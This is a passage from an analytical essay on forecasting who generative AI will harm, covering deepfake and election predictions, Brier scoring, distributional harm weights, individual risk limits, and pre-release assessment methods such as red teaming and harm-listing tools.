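The prediction that came closest to a specific release is in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a letter that 15 consumer, privacy and child-safety groups addressed to American regulators and prosecutors on August 14. Ten days earlier, xAI had released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" option that could produce nude videos. A test on August 11 found that users could apply this option to pictures the tool had generated, but not to real photos they uploaded.

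The groups called this limit a small choice that xAI could reverse at any moment. They wrote that removing it "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". A little over four months later, xAI added its image-editing button to X, and Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

"Torrent" was a fair description of what followed, but it is less clear whether the letter's condition was met. The letter concerned the "Spicy" option in Grok Imagine, while the surge came through Grok's account on X, a different way of using the system. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs*, a second letter written during the surge, acknowledges that the standalone app had made it harder to use real photos, and says that xAI then let the account undress people in a public feed. On a strict reading, the groups' condition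 was never met, but a looser reading could count it as met because xAI removed the same kind of limit in another part of the product.

The letter also showed less foresight than it appears to. Users had been asking Grok's account to undress women since May, three months before the groups wrote it. The groups understood the mechanism well but said little about who the victims would be, referring only to "those depicted" and giving Taylor Swift as an example. Their main concern about children was that weak age checks would let them use the tool, but thousands of the resulting images probably showed children.

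### The elections that experts worried about

Warnings about elections were more common than any of these, and less accurate. When deepfakes appeared, academics, politicians and journalists predicted serious trouble for the 2020 American election, but it didn't come. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, argues that the warnings helped prevent it by prompting platforms to do more, leading to new laws and alerting the public. AI tools were also still hard to get.

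The forecast may have defeated itself by prompting people to prepare, but the same argument could excuse any failed warning. The 2024 presidential election gives some evidence about one of the four explanations, difficulty of access. By then, anyone could clone a president's voice for a small sum, and the predicted wave still did not arrive, so access can't be the whole reason. Better preparation might still be part of it, since platforms made public commitments on election safety that year, as The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) mentions.

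In January 2024, before that year's elections, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, quote other predictions about the elections, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They conclude that AI had much less influence than expected, mainly because changing how people vote is very hard, whatever the method. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact in American general elections had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate.

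In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections that WIRED magazine had recorded. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, such as a Californian candidate's open use of a clone of his own voice when he had laryngitis. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Fact-checkers also found misleading edits made with ordinary tools far more often than deepfakes.

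Before the elections, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, and Simon and Altay were also sceptical. Both teams deserve credit for this, but it means they were judging their own forecasts. The WIRED collection also has the same weaknesses as other incident records, and a list of known fakes can't show how many votes the fakes changed.

Other researchers accept that deception was limited but think it is too narrow a test of harm. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, notes important exceptions in 2023 and 2024, in which people believed fraudulent deepfakes had an effect. It also found political uses that journalists and fact-checkers had not expected, because they were focused on deception. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust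 in elections and the media than to change opinions of any one candidate. That harm is slow and spread over a whole population, so counting fakes would not measure it.

The elections were nevertheless a poor place to look for the people generative AI was hurting most. WIRED recorded 78 political uses worldwide in 2024, while Thorn's survey, published the following March, implies that roughly a million American teenagers had been targets of deepfake nudes. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one political fake can reach thousands of voters, but most people who received the Biden call probably suffered little from it. Simon and Altay warn that a focus on elections can draw attention away from other harms, though nobody has shown that schools or regulators would have acted sooner if experts had talked less about elections. Experts did spend years worrying about prominent people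 and institutions while many of the victims were women and girls with no public role.

### Experts compared with a simple rule

A developer with no experts could simply assume that a new tool will first harm the people whom the last similar tool harmed.

| New capability | Victims of the last similar tool | Whom experts named | Main early victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping, 2017 | Women in edited photos | State leaders; women | Actresses |
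| Nudification apps, 2019 | Actresses | Women | Women in ordinary photos, later schoolgirls |
| General chatbots, 2022 | Minorities whom Tay and Lee Luda insulted | People prone to psychosis | Users, including some prone to psychosis |
| Public voice cloning, 2023 | Company executives | Elderly parents | Celebrities, voice actors and families |
| Grok's image button, 2025 | Women and girls | "Those depicted" | Mostly women |

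The rule does well on face-swapping and on Grok. On face-swapping, it does better than Brundage and colleagues and as well as *Deep Fakes*, which uses essentially the same reasoning. It also makes a sensible prediction for the 2024 elections, that campaigns would see more of the misleading edits they had faced before but no sudden disaster.

The forecast failed for nudification apps, which made it practical to target private people. It did worse for chatbots, because the danger moved from bystanders to users. Østergaard's forecast was much better because he started with an illness he knew well and asked how a chatbot would affect someone who had it.

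The rule's prediction for voice cloning depends on what counts as "similar". The next victims would be executives if the last similar tool is the voice software behind the 2019 energy firm fraud, but they would include grandparents if the comparison is with telephone fraud in general, since criminals had been deceiving grandparents for years without AI. The second comparison is more useful because it is based on the offence rather than the software. Chesney and Citron made the same kind of comparison when they reasoned from cyberstalking to deepfakes.

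A better rule might therefore be to start with the earlier victims of the same harm, whatever tool caused it. Forecasters using this rule would have expected fake nudes to harm former partners, cloned voices to harm grandparents, and chatbots to harm people with a history of delusions. They would still have missed the voice actors and the Danish student. The rule is also based on cases whose outcomes are already known, so only forecasts of future releases can test it.

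### Hindsight and lucky warnings

Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of various outcomes. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People showed hindsight bias: they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

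Hindsight also changes how people read old documents. The letter about Grok makes several complaints, including ones about age checks, the use of people's photos for training, and manipulative design. A reader in 2026 first notices the sentence about a torrent of deepfakes, but someone reading the letter in August 2025 could not have known which complaint would matter most.

People also remember successful warnings more often than failed ones. Suppose 200 commentators each warn about a different group and 5% of them are right, giving 10 successes and 190 failures. If journalists later remember eight of the successes but only one in 50 of the failures, they will remember about 12 warnings, and the commentators will seem to have a hit rate of about 67% instead of 5%. The predictions about women, psychosis and Grok are famous partly because they came true, so judging experts by them would overstate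 how accurate experts are in general.

A review of earlier forecasts should also look for false alarms, and Kapoor and Narayanan list several. In 2019 OpenAI held back the most capable versions of its language model GPT-2, partly because people might use them to produce misinformation. In 2023 news outlets reported fears that Meta's open release of its model LLaMA would cause a flood of misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no evidence that either model had led to large-scale voter persuasion. All of their examples involve misinformation, so they can't show how often warnings about other harms turn out to be wrong.

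It is too early to judge some predictions. The London panel ranked driverless vehicles used as terrorist weapons among the greatest threats, and its forecast covers a 15-year period that ends in 2034. When a forecast has no deadline, its supporters can always claim that the harm is still to come.

### The Brier score

A forecaster who gives probabilities can avoid most of these arguments. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared difference between the probability of each event and what happened:

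$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a developer gives a 0.9 probability that women will be most of the people depicted in abusive images, 0.6 that a school will report a case within 90 days, and 0.2 that a fake will force a candidate out of an election. Only the first happens. The score is

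$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2 + (0.6-0)^2 + (0.2-0)^2}{3} = \frac{0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04}{3} = 0.137.$$

This score is better than 0.25, and nearly all of the penalty comes from the forecast about schools, so the developer can see which belief to reconsider.

The score also discourages exaggeration. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, their expected score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If they say 100% to get attention, it worsens to 0.30. Campaigners and company lawyers may have good reasons to overstate or understate a danger, and scoring many of their forecasts would reveal either habit.

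Almost none of the earlier predictions can be scored in this way:

| Prediction | Group named | Probability | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | State leaders, swing voters | None | About five years | Sexual deepfakes mostly showed women |
| *Deep Fakes*, 2018 | Women | "In all likelihood" | None | Women were most of the victims |
| London panel, February 2019 | Elderly parents, among others | Ranks only | 15 years | Similar calls made the news in 2023 |
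| *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, December 2021 | Disadvantaged groups | None | None | The group is too broad to test |
| Østergaard, August 2023 | People prone to delusions | None | None | Doctors reported possible cases |
| Consumer groups, August 2025 | People depicted | "Would" | None | A surge came through another feature |

A forecast with a deadline and a confident tone can still be hard to score if its outcome is vague. Farid and McIsaac debated each other in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (August 2024). Farid, a computer scientist, wrote that AI misinformation "will definitely impact" the election, but that nobody knew how much. The election set a date, and "definitely" suggests a probability near 100%. But depending on what "impact" means, the forecast was either already true when he wrote it, because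 the fake Biden robocall had gone out in January, or impossible to check.

Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That figure is the share of people who said yes, not the probability of such attacks. If every respondent had thought the chance was 55%, all of them might have said yes. The prediction would also have been hard to check because, as they note, it is often hard to tell whether an attack used AI.

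Readers could assign probabilities to the old wording, as Lehner and colleagues suggest, but the letter's score would then depend more on the reader than on the consumer groups that wrote it. If readers took the groups' "would" to mean 90%, the letter would score 0.01, and if they took it to mean 60%, it would score 0.16. If they decided that the condition was never met, the letter would get no score.

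### Who and when

Forecasters can correctly predict who will be harmed but badly misjudge when. Even good forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The median answer was 2035 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, and 2030 among AI experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

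These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, not the harm it would cause. Developers should allow for new capabilities arriving sooner than forecasters expect, but harm doesn't always follow quickly. The first well-known school case involving fake nude images in Spain came more than four years after an app made them easy to create. Forecasters can also misjudge timing and still identify the victims correctly. Someone who expected AI image editors years later than they arrived could still have known that women would suffer most from them.

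Who will be harmed and when therefore need separate probabilities. In June 2019, just after DeepNude appeared, someone might have given a 90% chance that girls would be most of the victims if pupils began to make fake nudes of classmates, and a 20% chance that such a case would come to light within 90 days. Together, these give only an 18% chance that a case would come to light in that time and that girls would be most of the victims. No such case seems to have come to light within the 90 days, so the timing forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04. The forecast about girls could be scored only once there were enough cases to count. If the same person had instead given a 90% chance that girls would be victims within 90 days, they would have scored 0.81, even if they were right about who was in danger.

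## Counting harm to the most exposed people for more

A developer with a good forecast still has to decide whom to protect first. The obvious method is to work out the expected harm to each group, from its size, each member's chance of harm and the severity, and start with the largest total. But a small group in great danger can come low on such a list. In this invented example, a new tool threatens many adults with a minor harm and far fewer teenagers with a serious one:

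| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of harm in 90 days | 0.1% | 2% |
| Severity | 1 | 4 |
| Expected victims | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected harm | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected harm per person | 0.001 | 0.08 |

The adults rank first in total expected harm, although each teenager's expected harm is 80 times an adult's. A single figure for everyone would hide the teenagers' 1 in 50 risk of becoming victims, because 12,000 victims among 10.1 million people average out to about 1 in 840.

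A harm weight multiplies one group's expected harm so that it counts for more than equal harm to another group. A weight of 2 raises the teenagers' total to 16,000 and puts them first. The developer would then treat serious harm to one teenager as equal to minor harm to eight adults instead of four.

The choice of safeguard depends on how much harm each one would prevent, as well as on the ranking. Suppose one safeguard would prevent half the harm to adults (5,000 units), and another, at the same cost, would prevent three-quarters of the harm to teenagers (6,000 units). The developer should choose the one for teenagers even if harm to both groups counts equally. Giving more weight to the smaller group can change the decision only if the safeguard for that group would prevent less harm.

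### Estimates, research effort and moral judgement

People use "weighting" to mean correcting an estimate of risk, studying a group more closely, or judging that harm to the group matters more.

Suppose the developer decides that 2% was too low and the teenagers' risk is really 4%. Their expected harm rises to 16,000, the same as with a weight of 2. Unlike a weight, though, the new estimate changes the predicted number of victims from 2,000 to 4,000, and a count after 90 days could prove it wrong. A developer that raises its estimate to show concern for teenagers is publishing a forecast it does not believe, and its Brier score will probably get worse.

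Studying a group more closely improves the estimate of its risk without biasing it up or down. Teenagers are about 1% of the people in the example, so a random survey of 10,000 people would reach about 100 teenagers, of whom two would be victims, far too few to measure a rate. A separate survey of 5,000 teenagers should find about 100 victims, and might show that teenagers face less danger than the developer thought. To estimate the risk to the whole population, the researchers would have to weight the teenagers' results to match their 1% share.

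A moral weight represents how much harm to adults the developer would accept to prevent harm to teenagers, and surveys of victims cannot determine that amount.

### The Treasury's weights and the risk of counting twice

The British government has a formula for weights on money. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, starts from the idea that an extra £1,000 is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. The weight for a group is

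$$w = \left(\frac{\text{median income of the country}}{\text{median income of the group}}\right)^{1.3},$$

after an adjustment for the size and make-up of households. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of $2^{1.3}$, or 2.46, so a loss of £1,000 counts as £2,460. A group with twice the median gets 0.41.

The Treasury's weights are closer to an estimate than to a moral judgement, because they only reflect that an extra pound does more for a poorer person's well-being. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* (Adler, 2013) distinguishes this adjustment from a second one that economists can make, which gives extra moral priority to people whose well-being is low.

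A developer therefore should not apply the formula to a harm forecast whose severity scale already measures how badly a loss affects someone's life. Suppose a pensioner on half the median income loses £5,000, and the developer scores this as 2.46 times as severe as the same loss to someone on the median income. Applying the Treasury's weight as well would make the pensioner's loss count about six times as much ($2.46^2$), even though the developer judged it only 2.46 times as severe.

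Vulnerability is also easy to count twice. A fake nude might have a severity of 2 for an adult and 4 for a teenager, because the teenager has to go to school every day with people who saw it. If the developer also gives teenagers a weight of 2 because they are more vulnerable, the teenager's harm counts four times as much as the adult's, even though the developer thinks it is only twice as bad. To check for this, the developer can imagine a teenager and an adult who would suffer equally. Its reason for favoring the teenager belongs in the weight if it would still rather protect the teenager, and in the severity score if it wouldn't.

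### How governments have used weights

The Treasury's manual has encouraged weights since 2003, but officials have seldom used them to assess regulations. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) examined 907 assessments of proposed policies from 2016 to 2020 and found weights in five of the 489 British assessments and in none from the United States or the European Union. The paper did not cover tax and public spending, where the Treasury may use weights more often.

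One of the five, on discounts for energy bills, gave the poorest tenth of households a weight of 5.3 and the richest tenth 0.3, so a pound for the poorest counted about 18 times as much. Two others assessed rises in the minimum wage and weighted the gains to workers but not the costs to businesses. In the 2019 assessment, the £709 million that the rise cost businesses counted as a £922 million benefit to workers. Cecot and colleagues also note that both assessments assumed almost no effect on employment. Any job losses would have harmed some of the same low-paid workers.

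British health policy has a more established example. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, measures benefits in years of healthy life. Since 2022 it has multiplied these benefits by 1, 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much future health patients lose under existing care. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues) covers 91 decisions under this rule, of which 22 used a weight of 1.2 and 10 used 1.7. These weights do give priority to people who are worse off, because a year of healthy life is already a measure of well-being. They are also much smaller than the weights on energy bills.

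### Priority to the worse off

The best-known argument for a moral weight, applied to the example, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Preventing a given amount of harm matters more the worse off the person is.
2. The teenagers are worse off than the adults.
3. So preventing a unit of harm to a teenager matters more than preventing a unit of harm to an adult.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the idea behind the first premise the Priority View and distinguished it from a belief in equality. He compared badly off people to people high on a mountain, who would be just as short of breath if nobody lived below them. On this view, there is nothing good about harming the better off until everyone is equal.

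The Priority View does not specify how much extra a badly off person's harm should count. Adler describes a thought experiment for finding the number. Imagine taking a little well-being from one person and carrying it in a leaky bucket to someone who has half as much. How much could leak away before the transfer stopped being worth making? Anyone who would accept losing half gives the worse-off person a weight of 2. In the formula Adler uses, if one person is $K$ times as well off as another, the weight on the worse-off person is

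$$w = K^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly someone favours the worse off. With $K = 2$, a $\gamma$ of 1 gives a weight of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 2 gives a weight of 4. A $\gamma$ of 0 gives a weight of 1, which is the utilitarian position that equal harms count equally whoever suffers them.

Philosophers disagree about the first premise. David McCarthy, for example, defends the principle behind the Priority View but argues that the view itself fails on ethical and conceptual grounds.

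The second premise is a bigger problem for a developer, because a group can be in more danger without being worse off. Before the release, a teenager with a supportive family may be doing much better than an adult in debt. After it, the teenagers and adults who were harmed are all worse off. Priority to the worse off is therefore a better reason to give extra weight to the most severe harms, whoever suffers them, than to harms to teenagers. It also supports extra weight for a group that was already badly off, such as chatbot users who are ill and alone.

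### Consent, benefit and recourse

Another argument is that imposing a risk on someone who neither agreed to it nor gains from it is harder to justify than letting people take a risk for their own benefit. A woman shown in a fake nude did not agree to the risk and gains nothing from the tool, so harm to her should count for more than equal harm to a user.

Safety regulators already make similar distinctions. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide to decision-making at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggests limiting the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. Radiation experts set dose limits for workers and the public but not for patients, who benefit from their own X-rays. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) explains that limits for patients would often do more harm than good. These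 examples support treating imposed risks more strictly, but they do not show that harm to a bystander should count ten times as much.

This argument supports giving more weight to harm to people who are depicted, imitated or deceived than to harm to users, whatever their age. It would not support giving extra weight to harm to teenagers who choose to use a chatbot, unless they are too young to give meaningful consent. Adult users may not have accepted the risk either, if nobody told them that a chatbot could reinforce a delusion.

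Weak recourse is a less convincing reason for a separate weight. Someone who cannot get an image removed or money returned suffers for longer, but a developer can include that in the severity score. The remaining argument is that a company has an incentive to listen to customers who can complain, cancel or sue, and may neglect people who can do none of these things. A weight could correct for that neglect, although an outside complaints service might do so more directly.

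### Objections to weights

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are arbitrary. The Treasury uses an exponent of 1.3 for weights, but HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 for a closely related quantity when comparing present and future benefits, and cites estimates of up to 1.5. For a group on half the median income, exponents from 1.0 to 1.5 give weights from 2 to 2.8. NICE chose its cut-offs so that the average weight would match the one under its previous rule. The research organisation OHE complains that NICE has explained little about how it arrived at the cut-offs or how they relate to what the public wants. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* reports that a sample of the public gave the most extra weight to patients who lose about 65% of their expected health, rather than to those who lose nearly all of it.

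Supporters can reply that leaving weights out is also a choice. Adler argues that adding up unweighted money does not correspond to any plausible view of what makes society better off. This reply is weaker for a harm forecast, because utilitarians would add up unweighted severity, and utilitarianism is a serious position. *The use of distributional weights in benefit-cost analysis* argues that principled weights are easier to design than people commonly believe, though they need a lot of information. Supporters can also make the more practical reply that the exact weight may not matter. In the example, any weight above 1.25 puts the teenagers first, so people who favour 2 and people who favour 5 can agree on the ranking.

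Weights can also harm the people they are meant to protect. A weight on "women" may encourage the stereotype that women are fragile, and the easiest way to reduce weighted harm to teenagers may be to ban them from a tool. Suppose the tool in the example is a chatbot, and each teenager gains 0.1 units from it on average. Their total benefit is 10,000 units, which is more than the 8,000 units of harm. If the developer doubles only the harm, it becomes 16,000 and a ban looks sensible. If the developer doubles both, the benefit is 20,000 and the harm is 16,000, so a ban does more harm than good, as it did without any weight. A developer should therefore apply the same weight to a group's benefits and its harms.

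It also helps to attach the weight to a circumstance, such as severe harm or lack of consent, rather than to an identity, but this does not entirely remove the problem. NICE's rule does not mention age, but one of its two tests counts the total years of healthy life that patients lose. Wailoo and colleagues found that every decision given the top weight on this test concerned patients who started treatment before age 20. People over about 62 have too few healthy years left to get any extra weight from it. NICE's other test partly offsets this by using the proportion of remaining health that patients lose.

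A large weight on a small group can lead a developer to neglect a harm spread thinly over millions of people. With a weight of 20, the teenagers in the example would have 160,000 units, and the adults would still rank second if their harm rose tenfold. A safety team has limited hours, so extra work for one group usually means less for another. When NICE held a public dialogue about its weights, few participants had realised that paying for a new treatment displaces other care. According to NICE, learning this significantly changed their views, and many took a more nuanced position on whether and when extra weight is acceptable. Using modest weights reduces the danger, as does requiring the developer to report how much worse off each choice would leave the groups with lower weights.

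Finally, giving extra weight to named groups does not help people outside them. A victim of swatting belongs to no obvious group, and the Danish student who came to believe he could predict the stock market had no history of mental illness. Even within a named group, the average risk can hide a smaller group at much higher risk. The 2% risk to teenagers could be an average of 5,000 teenagers who face a 30% risk and 95,000 who face about 0.5%. HSE gives a real example. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk that gas would kill a member of the public in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough for regulators to consider broadly acceptable. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, and their tenants, many of them young, faced a much greater risk. The regulator responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average.

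### Limits on individual risk

A developer could instead set a maximum risk for any one person. HSE calls this an equity-based approach, because it gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If a risk is above the limit and nobody can reduce it, the activity is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits.

In the example, the developer might decide that nobody should face more than a 1% chance of a harm of severity 4 or above within 90 days. The adults are well within this limit, but the teenagers' risk is twice the limit. The developer would have to halve that risk before release, which would prevent 1,000 serious harms. The developer would not need to decide how many adults' harms equal one teenager's, and because the limit would be the same for everyone, it would not treat teenagers as a special class.

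A limit on each person's risk is not enough by itself, because it ignores how many people face the risk. The British guideline of 1 in 10,000 would permit 100,000 deaths a year from a chatbot with a billion users. Even the stricter level of 1 in a million, below which HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable, would permit 1,000. Both figures were designed for hazards such as industrial plants, not for products used by a large part of humanity.

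Regulators deal with this by limiting each person's risk while also trying to reduce the total. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends keeping the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, while restricting individual doses to avoid "severely inequitable outcomes". HSE expects companies to reduce even risks that are below its upper limit, as far as is reasonably practicable.

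HSE reports the criticism that limits can lead regulators to use unrealistic worst cases, which exaggerate the risk and lead to benefits at disproportionate cost. The choice of limit is also partly arbitrary, like the choice of weight. A limit protects individuals, but a developer can usually estimate only the average risk in a group. If the developer had not separated the teenagers from the adults, the average risk of 0.12% would have been well below a 1% limit.

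Limits still seem the better starting point for the most severe harms. They directly prevent a few people from bearing a very high risk, and a developer that discovers a new group in danger can apply the same limit at once. Weights are more useful below the limit, where the developer has to choose between safeguards that help different people.

### Choosing and publishing the weights

A developer should not set the weights alone, because it could choose numbers that make its own product look safe. NICE faces similar pressure from drug companies, which gain when a treatment gets a higher weight. Drawing on its public dialogue, NICE recommended that public values guide such decisions, rather than the priorities of people with financial or other interests in the result.

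But a simple public vote could fail the people most in need of protection, because adults outnumber teenagers by 100 to 1 in the example and could vote for a weight of 1 or less. ICRP treats the participation of affected people as part of respecting their dignity. People who have suffered a harm could reasonably help judge its severity, since they know what it was like, while a broader panel chooses the weights after learning who would lose protection as a result. An independent body could then publish a range of weights for all developers to use. Agreement may be hard to reach. HSE noted in its guide that there were no generally agreed values even for weighing a child's death against an elderly person's.

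Without agreement on the weights, a developer can publish its results under several sets of them. HM Treasury requires officials who use weights to show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones. It also asks them to vary uncertain assumptions and to calculate "switching values", the points where the preferred option would change. In the example, the switching value for the weight is 1.25.

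The table below varies both the weight and the teenagers' risk. The adults' expected harm is 10,000 throughout.

| Teenagers' risk | Weight of 1 | Weight of 2 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| 2% | 8,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| 3% | 12,000 | 24,000 | 36,000 |

If the risk is 3%, the teenagers rank first under every weight, so the developer can protect them without settling the moral argument. If it is 1%, they rank first only with a weight above 2.5. A developer unsure which figure is right would therefore learn more from a better survey of teenagers than from debating at length whether their weight should be 2 or 3.

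The developer should fix the sets of weights before it calculates the totals, so that it cannot pick the set that gives the most convenient answer. It should also publish the number of people in each group, their risk and the severity of the harm separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. After the 90 days, anyone who checks the forecast should compare the unweighted predictions with what happened.

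## What developers and regulators assess before release

A developer can weigh the harm to a group only if it has identified that group as one that could be harmed. Researchers have built several methods for listing such groups, companies publish documents about the risks of their products, and some laws require an assessment before release. Most of this work covers what could go wrong, much less of it covers who would be hurt, and very little estimates how likely that harm is.

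### Red teaming

In red teaming, a company pays people to attack its system before offenders do. OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, who together spoke 45 languages, according to its August 2024 system card (a company's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found). In some tests, the model unexpectedly imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then restricted it to a few approved voices and reported that a detector caught every meaningful departure from them in internal tests.

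Results like these are evidence about $b_g$ in the expected harm formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but they show almost nothing about $a_g$, the chance that somebody tries to harm a given member of a group. Someone testing an image editor doesn't have a real offender's motives, such as punishing a former partner or amusing classmates, so the test can't show whether offenders would choose actresses or schoolgirls. People who work with victims, such as teachers, police officers and helpline staff, would know more about that.

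Red teamers could still measure $b_g$ for each group by testing a filter on photos of consenting adults of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. They might find that the filter fails more often for some groups. They can't do the same with children, because making sexual images of a real child is a crime even in a test. Britain announced in November 2025 that it would change the law so that approved organisations could check whether models produce such images.

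### Stories and surveys from the public

Another method is to ask ordinary people what they expect. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people in the European Union to write a short story, set five years in the future, about generative AI damaging the news. They analysed 119 stories, by 35 news consumers, 41 content creators and 43 technology developers. Each participant wrote about a main character from their own group. Only news consumers described mental harm, and only consumers and content creators described addiction. A company that asks only its engineers may therefore miss some of the harms to users, although the groups were so small that a couple of stories could account for the difference.

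*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) used the same method with 106 Americans. Some imagined users who became dependent on a chatbot and ended up isolated, while others expected people with depression to benefit especially. The Danish psychiatric study later gave both expectations some support, finding some patients whom chatbots had possibly harmed and others who seemed to benefit. But a developer cannot tell from a collection of stories which outcome will be more common. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge this, describing scenario writing as a search for plausible futures rather than an attempt to predict events.

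Researchers can ask about victims more directly through surveys. *Particip-AI*, by Mun, Jiang and colleagues, surveyed 295 Americans, who each chose a use for AI, described the harm it could do through misuse and through failure, and said which groups would suffer most. The participants came from five ethnic categories and two age bands in roughly equal numbers. They raised some harms that experts' lists had covered less fully, including distrust of institutions, and many mentioned harm to mental health. They said less about environmental harm and the workers who label data. Because participants chose the use themselves, most answers concerned areas such as medicine, education and research. Only about one in twenty participants chose artistic expression, so the survey was unlikely to produce a forecast for an image editor.

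*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) examines which risks the public overlooks. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios, many based on real incidents, and gave one to each of 960 American adults in the summer of 2025. Half the participants read only how someone was using an imaginary chatbot and had to say what might go wrong. About 27% of their answers predicted that the chatbot would make up facts, and 28% predicted output that was poor in some other way. Few answers mentioned malicious use, though it was the most common cause of the incidents the same team had studied earlier.

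The study's design explains part of this. Most of the scenarios asked participants to imagine that they were the user, and few people imagine themselves misusing a tool. The sample was also unusual, since 93% of participants used generative AI. But the other half of the participants read a scenario that included the failure, and they tended to rate misuse and other problems with how people use AI as more likely than technical faults. People seem to find misuse quite believable once somebody describes it, but don't seem to think of it unprompted. A developer with a new image editor would learn little from asking the public what could go wrong, and would probably learn more by describing the misuse to women, teenagers and teachers and asking who it would happen to.

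These studies suggest that each kind of participant knows about the harms closest to their own experience. Users notice bad answers, and the people in *Particip-AI* worried about jobs, manipulation and mental health. Experts also raise concerns about data and the environment. None of the studies recruited people because someone had already depicted, imitated or deceived them, though those people are the most likely to know how offenders choose a target.

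### Tools that list harms

Companies also use forms that developers fill in before release. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for "responsible AI", mentions Microsoft's impact assessment template as one of many. Researchers have seldom tested whether such forms work. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams in a classroom each completed one of three forms for an invented video chatbot. The paper concludes that the forms could help people imagine harms.

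Newer tools automate part of the work of imagining harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a table that has a row for each kind of person involved and a column for each way the system could go wrong. For every cell, software writes a short scene, such as one in which the system rejects a qualified job applicant. Crowd workers and a language model then describe the harm that follows. In the study, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 described 4,113 harms for five systems. The people and the model found similar numbers of distinct harms but of different types, so the combined list was more varied than either alone.

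Nine professionals who reviewed the results said they had found affected people and harms they would not have thought of. They also pointed out that the tool's users no longer have to think of the harms themselves but do have to read through them. At one minute each, the roughly 820 harms for a single system would take nearly 14 hours to read, and the list does not show which matter most.

The five systems all made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hire someone or approve a loan, where the danger is a wrong answer. When someone uses an image editor to make a fake nude of a classmate, the editor does what the user asked, so a table with columns only for errors would omit this harm. In early trials, some scenes didn't specify what would happen after the system's decision, and both the crowd workers and GPT-3 responded with ways of misusing the system. Buçinca and colleagues rewrote the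 scenes to prevent this, which was sensible for their purpose. A developer of generative tools should instead give misuse its own columns.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses a similar table, with types of bias in the columns. The method is described as participatory, but the participants were 251 students at two European universities, mostly studying computer science and related subjects, and GPT-4 also gave answers. After an hour's lecture, the students read scenes about medical diagnosis and hiring and picked up to two harms from a list. The harm they chose most often was worse health for individual patients and stereotyping for marginalised groups of patients. Some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenes that contained no violence. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are perceptions, and that students cannot replace people with direct experience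 of the roles.

*Farsight* (2024) has the best-designed test. The tool sits beside the window in which a developer writes instructions for a language model. It compares the instructions with news reports in the AI Incident Database, shows a warning if many are similar, and suggests uses, affected people and harms. In the test, 42 Google employees first spent ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. They then worked on a different task with the full tool, a simpler version or an ordinary written guide. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

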